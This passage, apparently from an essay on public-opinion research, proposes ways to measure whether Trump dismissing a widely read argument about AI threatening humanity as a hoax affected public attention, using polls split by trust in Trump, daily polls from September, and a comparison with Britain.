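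Researchers would also need to report the results separately for people who trust Trump and people who don't. Liberals and conservatives have come to see the danger very differently, so the dismissal might reassure one group and alarm the other, leaving the average unchanged.

Daily polls from September could also help, since the thread and the administration's response were six days apart. If public attention had already peaked by 14 September, the attacks probably added little. If it kept rising, a comparison with Britain would be useful, because people there could read the same thread but their prime minister took the danger seriously instead of calling it a hoax. A similar rise in both countries would suggest that Trump's attacks made little difference to attention. The comparison would be imperfect, because many British people follow American politics.

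An experiment can't measure attention well, because it makes everyone read the text. Outside the laboratory, an attack might matter most to someone who would otherwise never have heard the argument. Pollsters could ask people where they first heard that AI might threaten humanity. Anyone who said they heard it from Trump when he was calling it a hoax would be a clear case of an attack spreading the idea.
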